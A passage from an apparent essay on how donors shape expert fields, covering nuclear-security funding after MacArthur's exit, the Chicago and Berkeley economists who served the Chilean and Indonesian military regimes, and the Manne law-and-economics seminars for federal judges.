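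The study leaves out donors who favor disarmament, on the grounds that their money is tiny by comparison. Its interviewees agreed about the imbalance, but a grant from a disarmament foundation could also lead to self-censorship. In *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, Egeland and Pelopidas call for fuller disclosure, and their own program refuses money from parties with a stake in nuclear weapons. The European Research Council funded the study.

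None of the think tanks appears to have published a reply. The Quincy Institute welcomed the study. Its magazine, Responsible Statecraft, covered the findings in *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* (2023), and Pelopidas later joined a panel recorded in the institute's *Think Tank Funding in America* (2025). The institute, which began with money from George Soros's and Charles Koch's foundations, argues for a more restrained US foreign policy, and a finding that weapons makers skew the debate helps its case.

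### Why MacArthur left

In 2015 MacArthur made nuclear risk one of its "big bets", large programs with a time limit. The goal was to end production of the highly enriched uranium and plutonium used in weapons and to eliminate existing stocks. The plan assumed that treaties and norms would be stable by 2025 and that governments would agree on a ban by 2030. By June 2020 the foundation had made 228 grants, worth $100.8 million, to 88 organizations.

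MacArthur hired a consulting firm, ORS Impact, to evaluate the program. Gienapp, Chew and colleagues (2020) found in *Nuclear Challenges* that grantees had produced credible proposals, reached senior congressional staff and kept unofficial talks between countries going. The grantees had also contributed to a few concrete decisions, such as the closure of a plutonium plant in South Carolina and federal research on running naval submarines on uranium unsuitable for bombs. But the evaluators saw no "clear line of sight" from these gains to stable treaties by 2025, and still less to a global ban. During the program, the United States had left three major agreements and the system of treaties had become "considerably weaker".

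The evaluators said the poor results might reflect the hostile environment, gaps in their data or flaws in MacArthur's plan. They suggested changes and listed remaining opportunities. At the end of 2020, the foundation itself decided to leave, according to its *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*. Its staff explained in *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* that they no longer saw how to reach their "ambitious goals" in time. This was a harsh test for the grantees, because no think tank could have kept President Trump in the Iran nuclear deal. By the same test, Carnegie's program would have looked like a failure until the Soviet Union began to collapse.

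An opinion piece in The Hill interpreted the decision as a loss of faith in step-by-step arms control and listed Ford, Hewlett, W. Alton Jones and other foundations that had left earlier. That explanation is too simple, because Hewlett had always intended its program to be temporary, according to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015), and the W. Alton Jones Foundation shut down altogether.

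### What the field lost and who pays now

Estimates of MacArthur's share of nuclear funding differ. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, puts private funding for nuclear issues at about $47 million a year, of which MacArthur gave about $15 million, or 32 percent. MacArthur estimated its own share at about 45 percent, but that estimate covered only philanthropic funding for civil society groups.

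The foundation gave $30 million in final grants to ease its exit, but the loss was still serious for groups with few other donors. Toma found a number of these among MacArthur's grantees. John Tierney, who ran the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, wrote to supporters "with considerable urgency" after more than two decades of MacArthur support (Tierney (2021), in *‘A big blow’*). MacArthur was winding down four big bets at about the same time, and Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down* reported that the nuclear grantees faced the most acute difficulties.

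Toma predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". There appears to be no public count of the jobs lost or groups closed, so it is hard to tell whether she was right. By her own figures, the funding gap after 2023 would be only about $5 million a year, because Longview Philanthropy, a newer donor, planned to give about $10 million a year. She was also arguing for new donors, and a fund at Founders Pledge paid for part of her report.

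Carnegie is now the field's largest private funder, according to an email from the Arms Control Association, which Carnegie supports. In April 2025 it formed a consortium with Longview, Founders Pledge, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. The consortium committed $10.2 million over two years, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). That is about $5 million a year, a third of what MacArthur used to give, and the members might have spent some of it on the subject anyway. In January 2026 Carnegie also gave $8.2 million to 20 organizations, part of it for a program to train new nuclear specialists, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2026).

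Several of these donors also fund work on AI. Longview makes grants on AI risk, and Founders Pledge has recommended the Horizon Fellowship to its donors. Carnegie has helped fund CNAS. In October 2025 it also announced grants to seven organizations to study how AI, cyberspace, quantum technology and activity in space affect nuclear risk (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2025). Robichaud, Carnegie's former program officer, moved to Longview to help run its nuclear program.

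### Influence and collapse

When a field relies on a few donors, a donor can shape the work it funds, and the field can collapse if the funding stops. These risks are easy to confuse, but they have different remedies.

A well-meaning donor can shape research without altering its findings. In 2015, Judith Reppy and Catherine Kelleher asked the MacArthur Foundation to fund further work on a nuclear disarmament project that Carnegie had first supported. MacArthur's staff told them to study stability with small arsenals instead, which changed the subject from abolishing nuclear weapons to keeping a few.

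The collapse that grantees feared was unrelated to their opinions, since even a group that agreed with MacArthur about everything could lose its staff.

Having more donors makes a research group less likely to lose most of its funding, even if the donors all think alike, provided they don't leave together. If each donor has a 10 percent chance of quitting in a given year, a group with one donor has a 10 percent chance of losing all its money. A group with five equal donors who decide independently has about a 0.9 percent chance of losing more than half. If the five decide together half the time and independently otherwise, that chance rises to about 5 percent. But if all five dislike the same research question, it will go unfunded however reliable they are.

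Long grants and endowments protect against both dangers, because a donor can't threaten to withhold money it has already given. One of Egeland and Pelopidas's interviewees felt somewhat reassured because the think tank's main funder could not easily pull out. Endowments can still fail, as one did at Cornell. In 1978 Ford gave the university $500,000 toward a permanent fund for its peace program, and Cornell agreed to add money each year, starting at $30,000 and rising over time. It never did, and by the 1990s Ford had turned to other subjects.

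A funding collapse also makes the next donor more powerful. Toma advised funders who want the field to focus on global catastrophic risks that their money would go unusually far after MacArthur's exit. She was probably right, since a group that has just lost a third of its budget can't easily argue about priorities. The consortium limits this power somewhat. Each member decides on its own grants, according to Open Nuclear Network's *PAX sapiens joins new philanthropic consortium to reduce nuclear risks*, so an applicant whom one funder rejects may still persuade another. In AI policy, where CSET got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy, a rejected applicant has fewer other funders to approach.

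## Chicago-trained economists in Chile and Ford Foundation economists in Indonesia

During the Cold War, American donors also paid to train economists for other countries. In Chile, graduates of the University of Chicago ran the economy for much of Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship, which lasted from 1973 to 1990. In Indonesia, economists whom the Ford Foundation had helped send to the University of California, Berkeley, advised General Suharto after he took power in 1966. Critics cite both as cases in which American funders chose another country's policies. Ford did pay for the Indonesian program, but the US government was the first to fund the Chilean one, and in both countries the economists owed their power to the military.

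### The Chicago agreement

The Chilean program began with Albion Patterson, a US foreign aid official in Chile. In 1953 he and Theodore Schultz, who chaired Chicago's economics department, discussed training Chilean economists. American officials disliked the left-wing economics at the University of Chile, the main public university. The US ambassador called its economics school "a communist nest", according to the Chilean journalist Daniel Matamala in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication.

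The aid agency nevertheless approached the University of Chile first. Its faculty was reluctant, partly because of Chicago's free-market reputation, so the agency turned to the Catholic University of Chile, a conservative institution whose dean wanted to modernize its economics teaching. In January 1955 the dean wrote that the American partner might be Chicago or the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *The Chile Project* (2023), Sebastian Edwards, a Chicago-trained Chilean economist, treats the letter as a sign that the pairing with Chicago was partly an accident. Valdés (1995), in *Pinochet's Economists*, the most detailed study of the program, argues that the dean mentioned MIT only to see how flexible Patterson was.

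The Chicago program in Chile was clearly meant to promote free enterprise. The 1955 agreement created an institute whose main task was to study the role of private enterprise in Chile's development. A 1959 US government plan listed support for the country's "movement toward free enterprise capitalism" among its aims.

The two universities signed a three-year contract in March 1956 and later extended it to 1964. Chicago professors taught and did research in Santiago, and Chilean graduates went to Chicago. Matamala counts 26 students between 1956 and 1964. Montes, in *Friedman's two visits to Chile in context*, puts the total from the Catholic University at almost a hundred, but only six Chileans earned a doctorate in economics at Chicago before 1973.

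The professors chose students for their ability, English and earlier training in economics. They did not ask about politics, though the English requirement favored people like Sergio de Castro, who had attended a bilingual private school. Chileans already at Chicago recommended later candidates, which may have made the group more uniform. One student, Ricardo Ffrench-Davis, later recalled taking the scholarship while "conscious of the political bias".

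The contract required students to return and teach, and by 1964 they dominated the Catholic University's economics department. This probably mattered more than any single appointment in government, because a professor can teach hundreds of future officials. Ernesto Fontaine, an early student, taught for decades, and his pupils included Edwards.

### How much of the money was philanthropic

Schultz had received $875,000 in US government grants, according to Inkstick's *Chile's Chicago Boys*, and the program began as foreign aid. Accounts of the foundations' role vary. Reinhardt's *Los "Chicago Boys"* (2012), a student thesis that draws heavily on Valdés, reports that the Rockefeller Foundation financed scholarships after the contract ended in 1964. The economist James Heckman implies in a prologue to Rosende's *La escuela de Chicago* that Rockefeller supported the link from the start, and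 the Hoover Institution credits Ford. Foundations seem to have sustained a program that the government had designed and launched.

The distinction between foundation and government funding may not have meant much in practice. *Strategic Philanthropy* (Kelly, 2013) describes Ford and Rockefeller as private partners of US foreign policy in Latin America between 1950 and 1975. They could gain access where the government couldn't, because many Latin Americans saw them as less political.

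Chilean businesses also supported the returning economists, who became known as the Chicago Boys. Agustín Edwards, who owned the newspaper *El Mercurio*, financed a think tank for them. Later, in 1975, a Chilean bank's private foundation invited the Chicago economist Milton Friedman to Santiago.

### From the Brick to the ministries

For years the Chicago Boys had a department but almost no political influence, and Montes finds that they had none in the two governments before 1970. That year some of them wrote an economic platform for Jorge Alessandri, the center-right presidential candidate. In *Interview with Arnold Harberger* (Levy 1999), Harberger, the Chicago professor closest to the Chileans, recalls that Alessandri's team found the platform too free-market and changed it until none of the economists who wrote it wanted to be associated with it. Salvador Allende, a Marxist, won with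 36 percent of the vote. His government took over banks and hundreds of companies, fixed thousands of prices and printed money to cover its deficits. Inflation passed 600 percent in 1973.

The economists kept meeting and produced a long plan nicknamed *El Ladrillo*, or "The Brick". Eleven Chicago Boys wrote chapters, and some centrists took part. According to Bastos, they meant it for the next presidential election. De Castro, the main editor, said they even proposed worker-owned firms on the Yugoslav model to win over the Christian Democrats, Chile's large centrist party.

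One author, Emilio Sanfuentes, was in touch with a retired naval officer who wanted such a plan. De Castro insisted the others knew nothing about this and were astonished to learn that the armed forces had the document. But there is evidence that all the authors met the officer at a hotel to discuss it. Edwards thinks nobody will ever settle the question, though he suspects the others had some idea who they were writing for.

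The armed forces overthrew Allende on September 11, 1973. The new regime closed Congress, killed about 3,000 people and tortured tens of thousands. Generals received copies of *El Ladrillo* the day after the coup, but they took on the Chicago Boys only as advisers and gave the ministries to officers and traditional industrialists, many of whom favored protection from imports. Inflation was still 369 percent in 1974.

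Harberger says his former students were "the only game in town" after the coup, meaning that nobody else had worked out how to transform the economy. That is partly true, but the regime had also jailed, exiled or silenced many of the economists who might have offered an alternative.

Friedman met Pinochet for about 45 minutes in March 1975 and urged sharp cuts in public spending and in the growth of the money supply. A month later the finance minister, Jorge Cauas, announced a recovery plan along those lines, and de Castro became economy minister. Edwards believes the Chicago Boys would have proposed this plan anyway and that Friedman's visit helped them defeat the slower approach that businessmen and many officers preferred. The regime's head of intelligence was then spying on the Chicago Boys, hoping to convince Pinochet that they wanted to sell state companies cheaply to their friends.

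### Shock, boom and crash

The government cut spending sharply, lowered tariffs from as much as 94 percent to a flat 10 percent, removed many regulations and weakened the unions. It privatized most banks and more than 500 state companies. Later it moved pensions into individual accounts with private firms and expanded both private health insurance and publicly subsidized private schooling.

In June 1979 the Chilean government fixed the currency at 39 pesos to the dollar. It expected a stable exchange rate to stop import prices from rising and pull other prices into line. Inflation fell more slowly than planned, so Chilean goods became steadily more expensive relative to foreign ones. As an invented example, if prices rise 30 percent in Chile and 10 percent abroad while the exchange rate stays fixed, Chilean goods become 18 percent more expensive relative to foreign ones (1.30 / 1.10 = 1.18).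 Imports grew faster than exports, and short-term foreign loans covered the gap.

By mid-1982 Chile could no longer sustain the fixed exchange rate. The government devalued the peso, which made dollar debts more expensive to repay, and the banking system collapsed. The government took over several of the banks it had deregulated. Output fell 14 percent and unemployment rose above 25 percent, according to *Milton Friedman in Chile* (Edwards and Montes 2022). Matamala puts the fall in output at 15 percent and unemployment at more than 30 percent.

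The table combines figures from Edwards and Montes and from Matamala.

| Period | Change in Chile's output |
|---|---|
| 1975, first year of the shock program | −12.9% |
| 1977 | Almost +10% |
| 1982 crisis | −14% |
| 1984–89 | Almost +7% a year |
| Whole dictatorship, 1973–90 | +2.9% a year |
| 1990–98, under elected governments | +7.1% a year |

Some of the growth after 1984 was recovery. An economy that has shrunk by 14 percent needs to grow about 16 percent to regain its earlier size, which takes a little over two years at 7 percent.

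It is hard to blame Chile's fixed exchange rate on Chicago's teaching. Friedman was a leading advocate of floating rates, although Montes found that he supported the Chilean peg when he visited again in November 1981. Chilean students remembered learning that there was nothing sacred about a fixed rate. The debt crisis of 1982 also hit Latin American governments that had never employed a Chicago economist. But Chile's economic team had a common training, and when the crisis began, it argued for letting the economy adjust by itself, while outside critics had no parliament in which to challenge that advice.

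The team also had close ties to business. The bank whose foundation invited Friedman in 1975 belonged to a conglomerate that bought privatized companies and collapsed in 1982. One of the conglomerate's senior executives, Rolf Lüders, had written his doctorate under Friedman and became finance minister after the crash. Matamala, a strong critic of the Chicago Boys, quotes the regime's former budget director as saying that big businessmen often discussed reforms with the people making them.

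Pinochet removed de Castro in April 1982. After some wavering he kept the market policies, but Hernán Büchi, finance minister from 1985 to 1989, was more pragmatic, and the government kept the peso competitive and built stronger institutions around the markets. The economist Joseph Stiglitz credits the later growth to this mix of markets and regulation, while Paul Krugman points to favorable conditions abroad that brought in foreign capital.

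In the early 1980s Chile's income per person was about the same as Costa Rica's and Ecuador's. By 2017 it was 45 percent higher than Costa Rica's and more than double Ecuador's. Edwards and Montes present this as a success for the reforms, which probably did help. But Bastos cites research by Escalante finding that income per person lagged for at least the first 15 years after the coup. Most of Chile's gain on its neighbors therefore came under elected governments.

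### The economists Ford kept in Chile

Ford also funded the other side. *Institucionalización científica y financiamiento filantrópico* (Quesada) describes an exchange between the University of Chile and the University of California that Ford financed from 1965 to 1975. After the coup, Ford helped endangered Chilean scholars, partly through the Social Science Research Council, an American body that supports academic research. The council's account (SSRC) describes a deluge of requests from Chile and Uruguay.

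Some of the regime's critics stayed and founded research institutes outside the universities. The best known was the Corporation for Latin American Studies (CIEPLAN), whose founders included the economist Alejandro Foxley, who led it, and Ffrench-Davis, who had a Chicago doctorate. Americas Quarterly lists the Ford Foundation and the Swedish, Dutch and German aid agencies among the supporters of such centers, and On Think Tanks adds Canada's development research agency. Because this money came from abroad, the regime could not cut off the salaries it funded the way it could at a public university. It could still have closed CIEPLAN, which Edwards and Montes call the only opposition institute the regime allowed, although other accounts describe several.

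Puryear argues in *Thinking Politics* that the intellectuals at these institutes deserve much of the credit for Chile's peaceful return to democracy. His work with the Ford Foundation gave him excellent access to them, but also a reason to think well of its grants. His claim is hard to test, but the institutes had a clear effect on appointments. When Patricio Aylwin became president in 1990, Foxley became finance minister and several of his colleagues took economic posts.

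Foxley and his colleagues had severely criticized Pinochet's policies, but in office they deepened many of the reforms. They kept the open economy and the private pension system, and raised some taxes to pay for social programs. Poverty fell from 24 percent of the population in 1989 to 5 percent in 2016 by the World Bank's measure, and from 68 percent in 1990 to 8.6 percent in 2017 by Chile's own current standard, which is stricter.

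This convergence may have happened because Foxley's team saw growth return and accepted what worked. Or the dictatorship may have moved the limits of respectable opinion so far that even its critics worked within them. Bastos, who admires the Chicago Boys, says they completely shifted the range of acceptable policy in Chile. Critics also fault the institutes for putting experts in the place of political parties. In October 2019 more than a million Chileans protested against inequality and the privileges of the elite, and the private pension system was one of their main grievances. Dissenting experts had been in government for years by then, so having a choice of experts had not ensured that officials heard these complaints.

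Foreign funding was still valuable in Chile. In 1990 a new government could immediately appoint economists from a second trained group that had a record of public criticism. Donors had paid for this over many years with no prospect of early influence.

### Berkeley and Jakarta

Ford's role in Indonesia was more direct. In the 1950s it paid for Berkeley professors to teach economics at the University of Indonesia and for Indonesian graduates to study in the United States. Bruce Glassburner, one of the professors, told the American journalist David Ransom that they had "plugged a hole" and trained 40 or so economists. Ransom's article is online as *Berkeley Mafia and Indonesia's 1965 Genocide* (2012). By the time the professors left in 1961 and 1962, returning graduates were running the faculty, much as in Santiago.

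In October 1965 the Indonesian army crushed a failed coup and blamed it on the Communist Party. Over the following months soldiers and civilian militias killed at least 500,000 people. General Suharto pushed aside President Sukarno in 1966. The economists had given seminars at the army's staff college, and Suharto then appointed five of them as his team of economic experts. A January 1967 law invited foreign investors back.

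By conventional measures the economists did well. Inflation fell from over 600 percent in 1966 to around 10 percent by 1969, and the economy grew by roughly 7 percent a year until the Asian financial crisis of 1997. Oil revenue helped a great deal in the 1970s. Corruption around Suharto's family grew with the economy.

Ransom published his accusation in the left-wing magazine *Ramparts* in 1970 and expanded it in *Ford Country: Building an Elite for Indonesia* (1975). He argued that Ford and Berkeley had prepared a group to run the country in American interests, and he tied their rise to the massacre. He had interviewed people at Ford, the State Department and several universities, as well as Indonesians for and against Suharto. His best evidence of Ford's part in the new government was that a Ford staff member, Frank Miller, claimed the team of experts was his idea (*Berkeley Mafia and Indonesia's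 1965 Genocide*). Peter Dale Scott later examined Western responsibility more broadly in *North American Universities and the 1965 Indonesian Massacre* (2014).

Ford's defenders can fairly reply that the Berkeley professors had left three years before the killings, and that the army had its own reasons to destroy the Communist Party and needed no economists to do it. *Economists with Guns* (Simpson, 2008), a history based on declassified records, also gives the US government a much larger role. It examines why Americans gave up their hopes for Indonesian democracy and supported Suharto's regime.

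The reply is weaker on what happened afterward. The economists chose to serve a government that had just presided over mass murder, and their competence made that government more attractive to lenders and investors. Miller may have been boasting, but even a boast suggests he saw nothing wrong with a foundation helping to staff a military government.

### What the training caused

In Chile, the training created a group of economists with a plan, a shared way of reasoning and control of a university department. Pinochet tried industrialists and colonels first, and might well have stayed with them if this group had not existed. The training also had effects that did not depend on a dictatorship. Fontaine brought cost-benefit analysis to the Chilean state as an academic consultant, according to a review of Sebastian Edwards's *The Chile Project*. By 1999, Harberger counted about 25 government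 ministers and more than a dozen central bank presidents among his former students, some of them in democracies such as Costa Rica.

The dictatorship determined how far and how fast the reforms went. Industrialists strongly opposed the tariff cuts, and in a working democracy both they and the unions would have had allies in Congress. An elected government would probably not have survived two deep recessions in eight years. *El Ladrillo* suggests that the same economists might have compromised more in a democracy. They had been ready to include worker-owned firms to win centrist votes, but they dropped such compromises once they no longer needed the votes.

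The content of the training seems to have mattered less than its critics suppose. Ffrench-Davis studied at Chicago but opposed the dictatorship's policies throughout its rule. Berkeley was not known for free-market doctrine, yet its graduates also ended up working for a general. Both groups were respected as technical experts at a time when soldiers had seized power and faced runaway inflation.

The Ford and Rockefeller foundations were central to building up academic economics in Colombia in the 1960s. *Becoming Economic Experts*, a study of that effort, finds less conflict there than in countries with strong rival schools, and warns against drawing general lessons from Chile.

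Many of the Chicago Boys believed they had learned a neutral science, and donors later made the same claim about economics courses for US judges. Kelly argues that the foundations' most lasting effect in Latin America was to spread the idea that science, not politics, should guide policy. A minister who believes this can regard objections from unions or pensioners as ignorance, and under Pinochet ministers did not have to answer them.

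## Economics seminars for federal judges: the Manne program and the Olin Foundation

Law and economics is a way of judging legal rules by their effects on costs and incentives. Under the economic test, a warehouse owner who decides against a $10,000 sprinkler system and then has a fire was negligent only if the system cost less than the expected loss, which is the chance of a fire multiplied by the damage. If the chance is 2 percent and the damage is $300,000, the expected loss is $6,000 and the owner acted reasonably. If the damage is $1 million, the expected loss is $20,000 and the owner was negligent. By similar reasoning, a criminal penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught should exceed the gain from the crime.

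These ideas were on the fringe of American law around 1970. By 1990, about 40 percent of sitting federal judges had taken a two-week course in the economics behind them. The law professor Henry Manne organized the course, and companies and conservative foundations supported it. Manne did not need to place anyone in government, because the judges he taught already had lifetime appointments.

### Two weeks in Florida

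Manne first taught economics to law professors at the University of Rochester. In 1973 he turned down Yale for the University of Miami, which gave him the freedom to start a Law and Economics Center, according to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog (2014). The center moved with him to Emory University in 1980 and to George Mason University in Virginia in 1986.

The first course for judges ran for two and a half weeks in Key Largo in November 1976. Manne invited every federal judge with life tenure and offered to cover their expenses. He hoped for 25, but 19 came. He then cut the course to two weeks, and from 1977 until the late 1980s more judges applied than he could take. He admitted them in order of application so that nobody could accuse him of picking judges to suit his donors. This account comes from Henry Butler's *The Manne Programs in Economics for Federal Judges* (1999). Butler is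 not a neutral source, since he directed the center for two years and calls Manne a close friend, though he also says he resigned "in anger".

The early teachers included Milton Friedman, who opposed most regulation, and Paul Samuelson, who liked to tell the judges that he was there to provide "ideological balance". In the 1991 timetable, which Butler reprints, Samuelson and Orley Ashenfelter, a labor economist at Princeton, taught only four of the 14 classes, on statistics, finance and trade. Armen Alchian of the University of California, Los Angeles, Charles Goetz of the University of Virginia and Butler taught the other ten, on prices, monopoly, corporations, property rights and law. George Priest, a Yale law professor who often taught for Manne, later wrote that Manne had kept the liberal economists to subjects where they could do little harm.

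Manne raised early money by writing to eleven large corporations about what the course could mean for antitrust law. Ten sent $10,000 each within a few weeks, and the eleventh paid soon afterward. In January 1980 the *Washington Post* reported that the center had 105 corporate donors and that at almost any time at least one of them had a case before a federal judge. Manne then promised the judiciary's ethics committee that only foundations without ties to companies would pay the judges' direct expenses. Corporate gifts would go to overhead and to courses for professors. The change was limited, because corporate money still helped keep the center running.

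That August the committee ruled that judges could accept such trips if they reported them, but had to decline if a sponsor or funder was likely to be in litigation related to the seminar's topics. A public interest law clinic at Georgetown University asked for an investigation of the center, but the committee's chairman, Judge Howard Markey, refused on grounds of academic freedom.

### Measuring what the course did

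The best evidence on whether the course changed judges' decisions comes from Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, an article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. They matched Manne's attendance lists to about 200,000 appeals court cases from 1970 to 2005 and about a million criminal sentences that trial judges imposed between 1992 and 2003. In simplified form, they estimated

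y = (judge effect) + (court-year effect) + γP + ε

Here y is a judge's decision or a score for the language of an opinion, P is 1 in the years after the judge took the course and 0 before, and γ is the change in y after the course. As in the study of company donations to nonprofits, the judge effect removes fixed traits, such as the party of the appointing president. The court-year effect limits the comparison to judges on the same court in the same year, who should face similar cases because courts assign most cases at random.

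Ash and colleagues compared judges only with others who took the course in different years. They left out judges who never went, because those judges' rulings already differed and were changing differently over time. The results therefore can't show how the course would have affected judges who never attended. They are also better at showing effects over a few years than over decades, since the comparison judges eventually took the course too.

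The researchers scored the language of opinions with software that represents words as points and places words used in similar contexts close together. An opinion scores high if its words lie near terms such as "transaction costs" and "deterrence". The table gives the main short-run results from the 2024 manuscript of *Ideas Have Consequences*, with intervals calculated from its standard errors.

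| After the course | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language in appeals opinions | +0.36 standard deviations | 0.10 to 0.61 |
| Appeals votes against labor and environmental agencies | +16 points | 3 to 29 |
| Conservative appeals votes, economic cases | +30 points | 5 to 56 |
| Conservative appeals votes, other cases | +6 points | −9 to 20 |
| Trial judge imposes any prison sentence | +6 points | 1 to 12 |
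| Length of sentence | +20% | 0% to 43% |

The prison result is the most surprising, because the course barely covered criminal law. Economic reasoning could also have led judges to give either harsher sentences to deter crime or shorter ones because prisons are expensive. The effect looked smaller for drug crimes, and Ash and colleagues connect this difference to Friedman's lectures in favor of legalizing drugs. But the difference is only about half its standard error, so it could easily be chance.

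### How far to trust the numbers

The main concern is that judges may have signed up when they were already becoming more conservative. First-come admission reduces this concern, because the year a judge got in depended partly on how quickly the application arrived. The appointing president's party also didn't predict the year of attendance. However, in three of the four versions of the analysis, votes against the agencies were already rising in the three years before the course. That rise disappears in some alternative versions, such as one that gives each judge a separate time trend, while the jump after the course remains. Ash and colleagues concede that they cannot fully rule out an existing conservative shift as the explanation.

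Some of the results are also too sensitive to the method. Those on language and on the agencies hold when each judge is weighted equally in each year, but not when each case is. Adding judges who never attended eliminates the effect on language, but not the effects on the agencies and sentencing. Nonrandom assignment of cases is less of a worry. Other scholars have found it in four of the appeals courts, but dropping those courts makes little difference.

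The size of the effect on the agencies is hard to believe. According to the manuscript's summary table, judges voted against these agencies 87 percent of the time on average, which leaves little room for a 16-point rise. Appeals courts usually side with agencies, so the table's label may be reversed. Even then, a two-week lecture course would have more than doubled a rate of about 13 percent, which would be a remarkable result.

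Ash and colleagues also calculate that the course could account for 10 percent of the rise in conservative voting on the appeals courts. They multiply a long-run effect of 5 points by the 40 percent of judges who attended, which gives 2 points of a 20-point rise. But the interval around the 5-point estimate runs from −9 to 19, so the same calculation puts the course's share anywhere from below zero to 38 percent.

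The evidence is weakest on antitrust, the subject Manne used to raise money. The 2022 version of *Ideas Have Consequences* listed laxer antitrust enforcement among its main findings. The published summary omits this claim. The later manuscript has only about 100 antitrust cases in its short-run sample, and its antitrust estimates are mostly noisy.

It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the two-week course itself. Butler counts 364 federal judges, active and semi-retired, who had taken the basic course by 1998, and 220 of them had also taken one on statistics and accounting. The center mailed its graduates reading material and invited them to further events. Among Republican appointees, graduates were more likely to join the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers. The estimates cover all of this together. They are good evidence that something about the program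 influenced judges, but rather poor evidence of how much.

### Olin's bet on law schools

The economist Siying Cao found that, in federal trial courts, a judge's law school education predicted the use of economic language, while training after appointment did not. This conflicts with Ash and colleagues, who found that training had an effect in the trial courts too. If Cao is right, a donor who wants judges to think like economists would do better to fund law professors than seminars for judges.

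The John M. Olin Foundation, set up by a chemicals and munitions manufacturer, was among Manne's patrons and paid for Butler's law degree. In 1989 Judge Anthony Alaimo of Georgia wrote to the foundation's president to praise the seminars. He said that teaching economics to federal judges was where "the greatest favorable economic impact could be generated at the lowest cost".

Olin's larger project was to pay for law and economics programs at leading law schools. *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (Princeton University Press), by the political scientist Steven Teles, draws on the foundation's own files to describe this work. According to the Cato Institute, conservatives could either set up outposts in hostile schools such as Yale and Harvard or take over a whole school, as Manne did at George Mason. Farrell and Kimberly (2009) write in an online discussion of the book that Olin's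 money reached many faculties that were not conservative, including Berkeley's.

Elite law schools were attractive to a donor interested in courts. Frank Buckley, a later director of Manne's center, observed that federal judges come disproportionately from top law schools. These schools also train many of the professors who teach at other law schools. A skeptical dean could also accept a program in economics more easily than one in conservative legal thought, because economics was already a respected discipline.

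Foundation heads such as Olin's James Piereson stayed in their jobs for decades and practiced what Teles calls "spread betting", according to Philanthropy Daily. They gave small grants to many people, expecting most to fail and a few to do very well. Open Philanthropy instead launched CSET with a single large grant.

The programs succeeded, but the field moved away from its sponsor. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, reports Teles's finding that moderate liberals came to dominate law and economics as it entered the mainstream. The field also became more mathematical, so fewer lawyers could follow it. Olin probably had to accept this risk, since a top faculty that let a donor choose its professors would soon lose the reputation the donor was paying for. *What Consequences Do Ideas Have*, a review of Teles's book, ranks academic law and economics as a less important part of the conservative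 legal movement than public interest law firms or the Federalist Society.

### A useful tool or one school's assumptions

Many judges said the seminars taught them to notice consequences they had been ignoring. Robert Carter, a New York judge who regarded himself as a social progressive, thought the teachers had "Neanderthal views on race and social policy", but he came back for two more courses. He wrote that his views hadn't changed, but that he had learned to weigh the cost of a social good against the gain. A study by Baye and Wright, which Ash and colleagues cite, found that parties were less likely to appeal the antitrust decisions of judges with economic training. This suggests that the judges learned something useful, at least in that field.

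Other evidence suggests the course taught conclusions as well as methods. Graduates' opinions used more economic concepts but no more statistical language, and possibly less. Later judges didn't cite those opinions more often. Graduates' rulings shifted against labor and environmental agencies, the regulators that early law and economics scholars criticized most.

According to a 1979 *Fortune* article, Alchian told the judges that he would refuse to use a magic capsule that cleaned all the air in Los Angeles, because poor tenants would then pay higher rents. But the extra rent would only move money from tenants to landlords, while the cleaner air would be a gain that costs nothing. By the efficiency standard that law and economics usually applies, he should have used the capsule. His answer depended on an assumption about who should bear the cost, which judges new to the subject might have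 mistaken for economic analysis.

When judges pressed him in evening discussions, Samuelson said he agreed with his colleagues about how markets work but not about the proper role of government. The judges spent two weeks on the shared theory and perhaps an evening or two on the disagreement, though the disagreement matters more in a case about regulation. E. Grady Jolly, an appeals judge in the South, wrote that the courses gave him "a principled basis for deciding close cases". In 1993 he rejected an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) plan to make local companies pay for a new water supply after groundwater contamination. He may well have been right, but the agency's lawyers had no chance to respond to what he had been taught at a resort years earlier.

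A comparable course run by the program's critics would have helped, but Manne had no real competitor. Judge Paul Michel, an admirer, wrote in 1999 that nobody before or since had offered anything comparable to Manne's program. Universities and the judiciary's own training center did run shorter seminars.

The 2022 version of the study says that the evidence can't show whether the seminars gave judges a useful tool or persuaded them ideologically, and that perhaps they did both. That seems right. Judges who had never studied economics probably decided some cases better afterward, and also came to share assumptions that few of them had heard anyone seriously challenge.

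### Disclosure rules

The judiciary has mostly addressed the seminars' funding rather than their content. In 2006 the Judicial Conference, its governing body, adopted a disclosure policy that took effect in January 2007. Under the Judicial Conference's *Guide to Judiciary Policy* (2024), a private sponsor that pays judges' expenses must publish the program's topics, speakers and sources of money. Judges must check that the sponsor has done so and file their own report within 30 days of the event. The rule applies to payments above $525, according to U.S. Courts, and exempts bar associations and a few other bodies.

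Sponsors must name everyone who gave money for the program or for educating judges in general. But a sponsor that pays with general revenue or gifts raised for other purposes need only name itself, so a company that gives to a law school without mentioning judges may never be disclosed.

Compliance with the disclosure rules has been patchy from the start. The Center for Public Integrity, a news organization, collected reports from 2008 through 2012 and found that many were incomplete, missing or hard to locate. For *When judges get free trips to luxury resorts, disclosure is spotty* (2024), NPR obtained attendance lists for eight George Mason events held between 2021 and 2023. In nearly 40 instances, judges filed their reports months or years late, after NPR began asking. In 13 cases, judges had also left the benefits off their annual financial disclosures.

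Presidents from both parties had appointed the judges, who included Robert Conrad, by then the head of the office that carries out the judiciary's policies. NPR found no sign that anyone had deliberately hidden a trip. It could make the comparison only because George Mason is a public university subject to Virginia's open records law. Private hosts don't have to release their lists, so the true number of missing reports is presumably higher.

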